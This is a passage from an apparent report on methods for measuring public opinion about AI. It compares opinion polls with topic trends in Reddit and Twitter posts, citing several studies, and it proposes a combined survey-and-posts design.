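### Answers to questions and unprompted posts

Pollsters such as AP-NORC, Quinnipiac and Ipsos, which all asked about AI in 2026, can estimate how many people hold a view when asked. A topic trend shows how often active users bring up a subject without being asked. Most people could be worried about losing their jobs to AI even if only 2% of posts about AI mention it. Ethics seldom came up in the study of trust on Reddit, which Drexel University says may reflect how people communicate on social media more than what they care about.

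Posts have an advantage over surveys when something unexpected happens. A pollster writing questions in July 2025 would probably not have asked how people would feel if OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, but users posted their reactions on r/ChatGPT within hours. Researchers can also use old posts to study a new question, but they can't go back and survey people in 2022.

Continuous surveys reduce this gap. *Support for AI Development* (2024) presents a daily survey of American adults, designed to give comparable answers from before, during and after any important event. It still covers only the questions its author thought to ask. Changes in vocabulary affect surveys too. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns that AI is "a varied and shifting concept", so people who answer the same question in 2018 and 2026 may have different technologies in mind.

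Few studies have compared surveys with social media analysis. In *Balancing risks and benefits*, Kouloukoui, de Marcellis-Warin and Warin (2025) surveyed 1,013 people in 2018 and 1,000 in 2021, and analysed about 7.5 million tweets from the same period. In the surveys, 82% were concerned about job losses and 87% about privacy. Twitter users also raised ethical concerns and the use of algorithms. Concern about risks stayed constant, while people came to see slightly more benefits.

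The two sources broadly agree that people worry about AI, but this is a weak test of whether tweets can track opinion. Two surveys measure only one change per question, and with about 1,000 people in each, even random samples would miss most changes smaller than three or four percentage points. If concern hardly changed, tweets could look stable whether or not they track opinion.

*Using Data from Reddit, Public Deliberation, and Surveys to Measure Public Opinion* makes a similar comparison for self-driving cars. It adds surveys that people answer after discussing the subject with others, and treats differences in content and audience as something to explain. This seems fairer than assuming that the survey is right and the posts are wrong wherever they differ, since a Reddit discussion may be closer to deliberation than to a questionnaire.

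A stronger test would add an open question to a monthly survey, such as "What, if anything, have you been thinking about AI lately?" Researchers could label the answers and that month's posts with the same codebook, then check over two or three years whether each topic rises and falls in both at the same time. If job losses became more common in the posts but not in the answers, the cause would probably be the platform or the people who post there.
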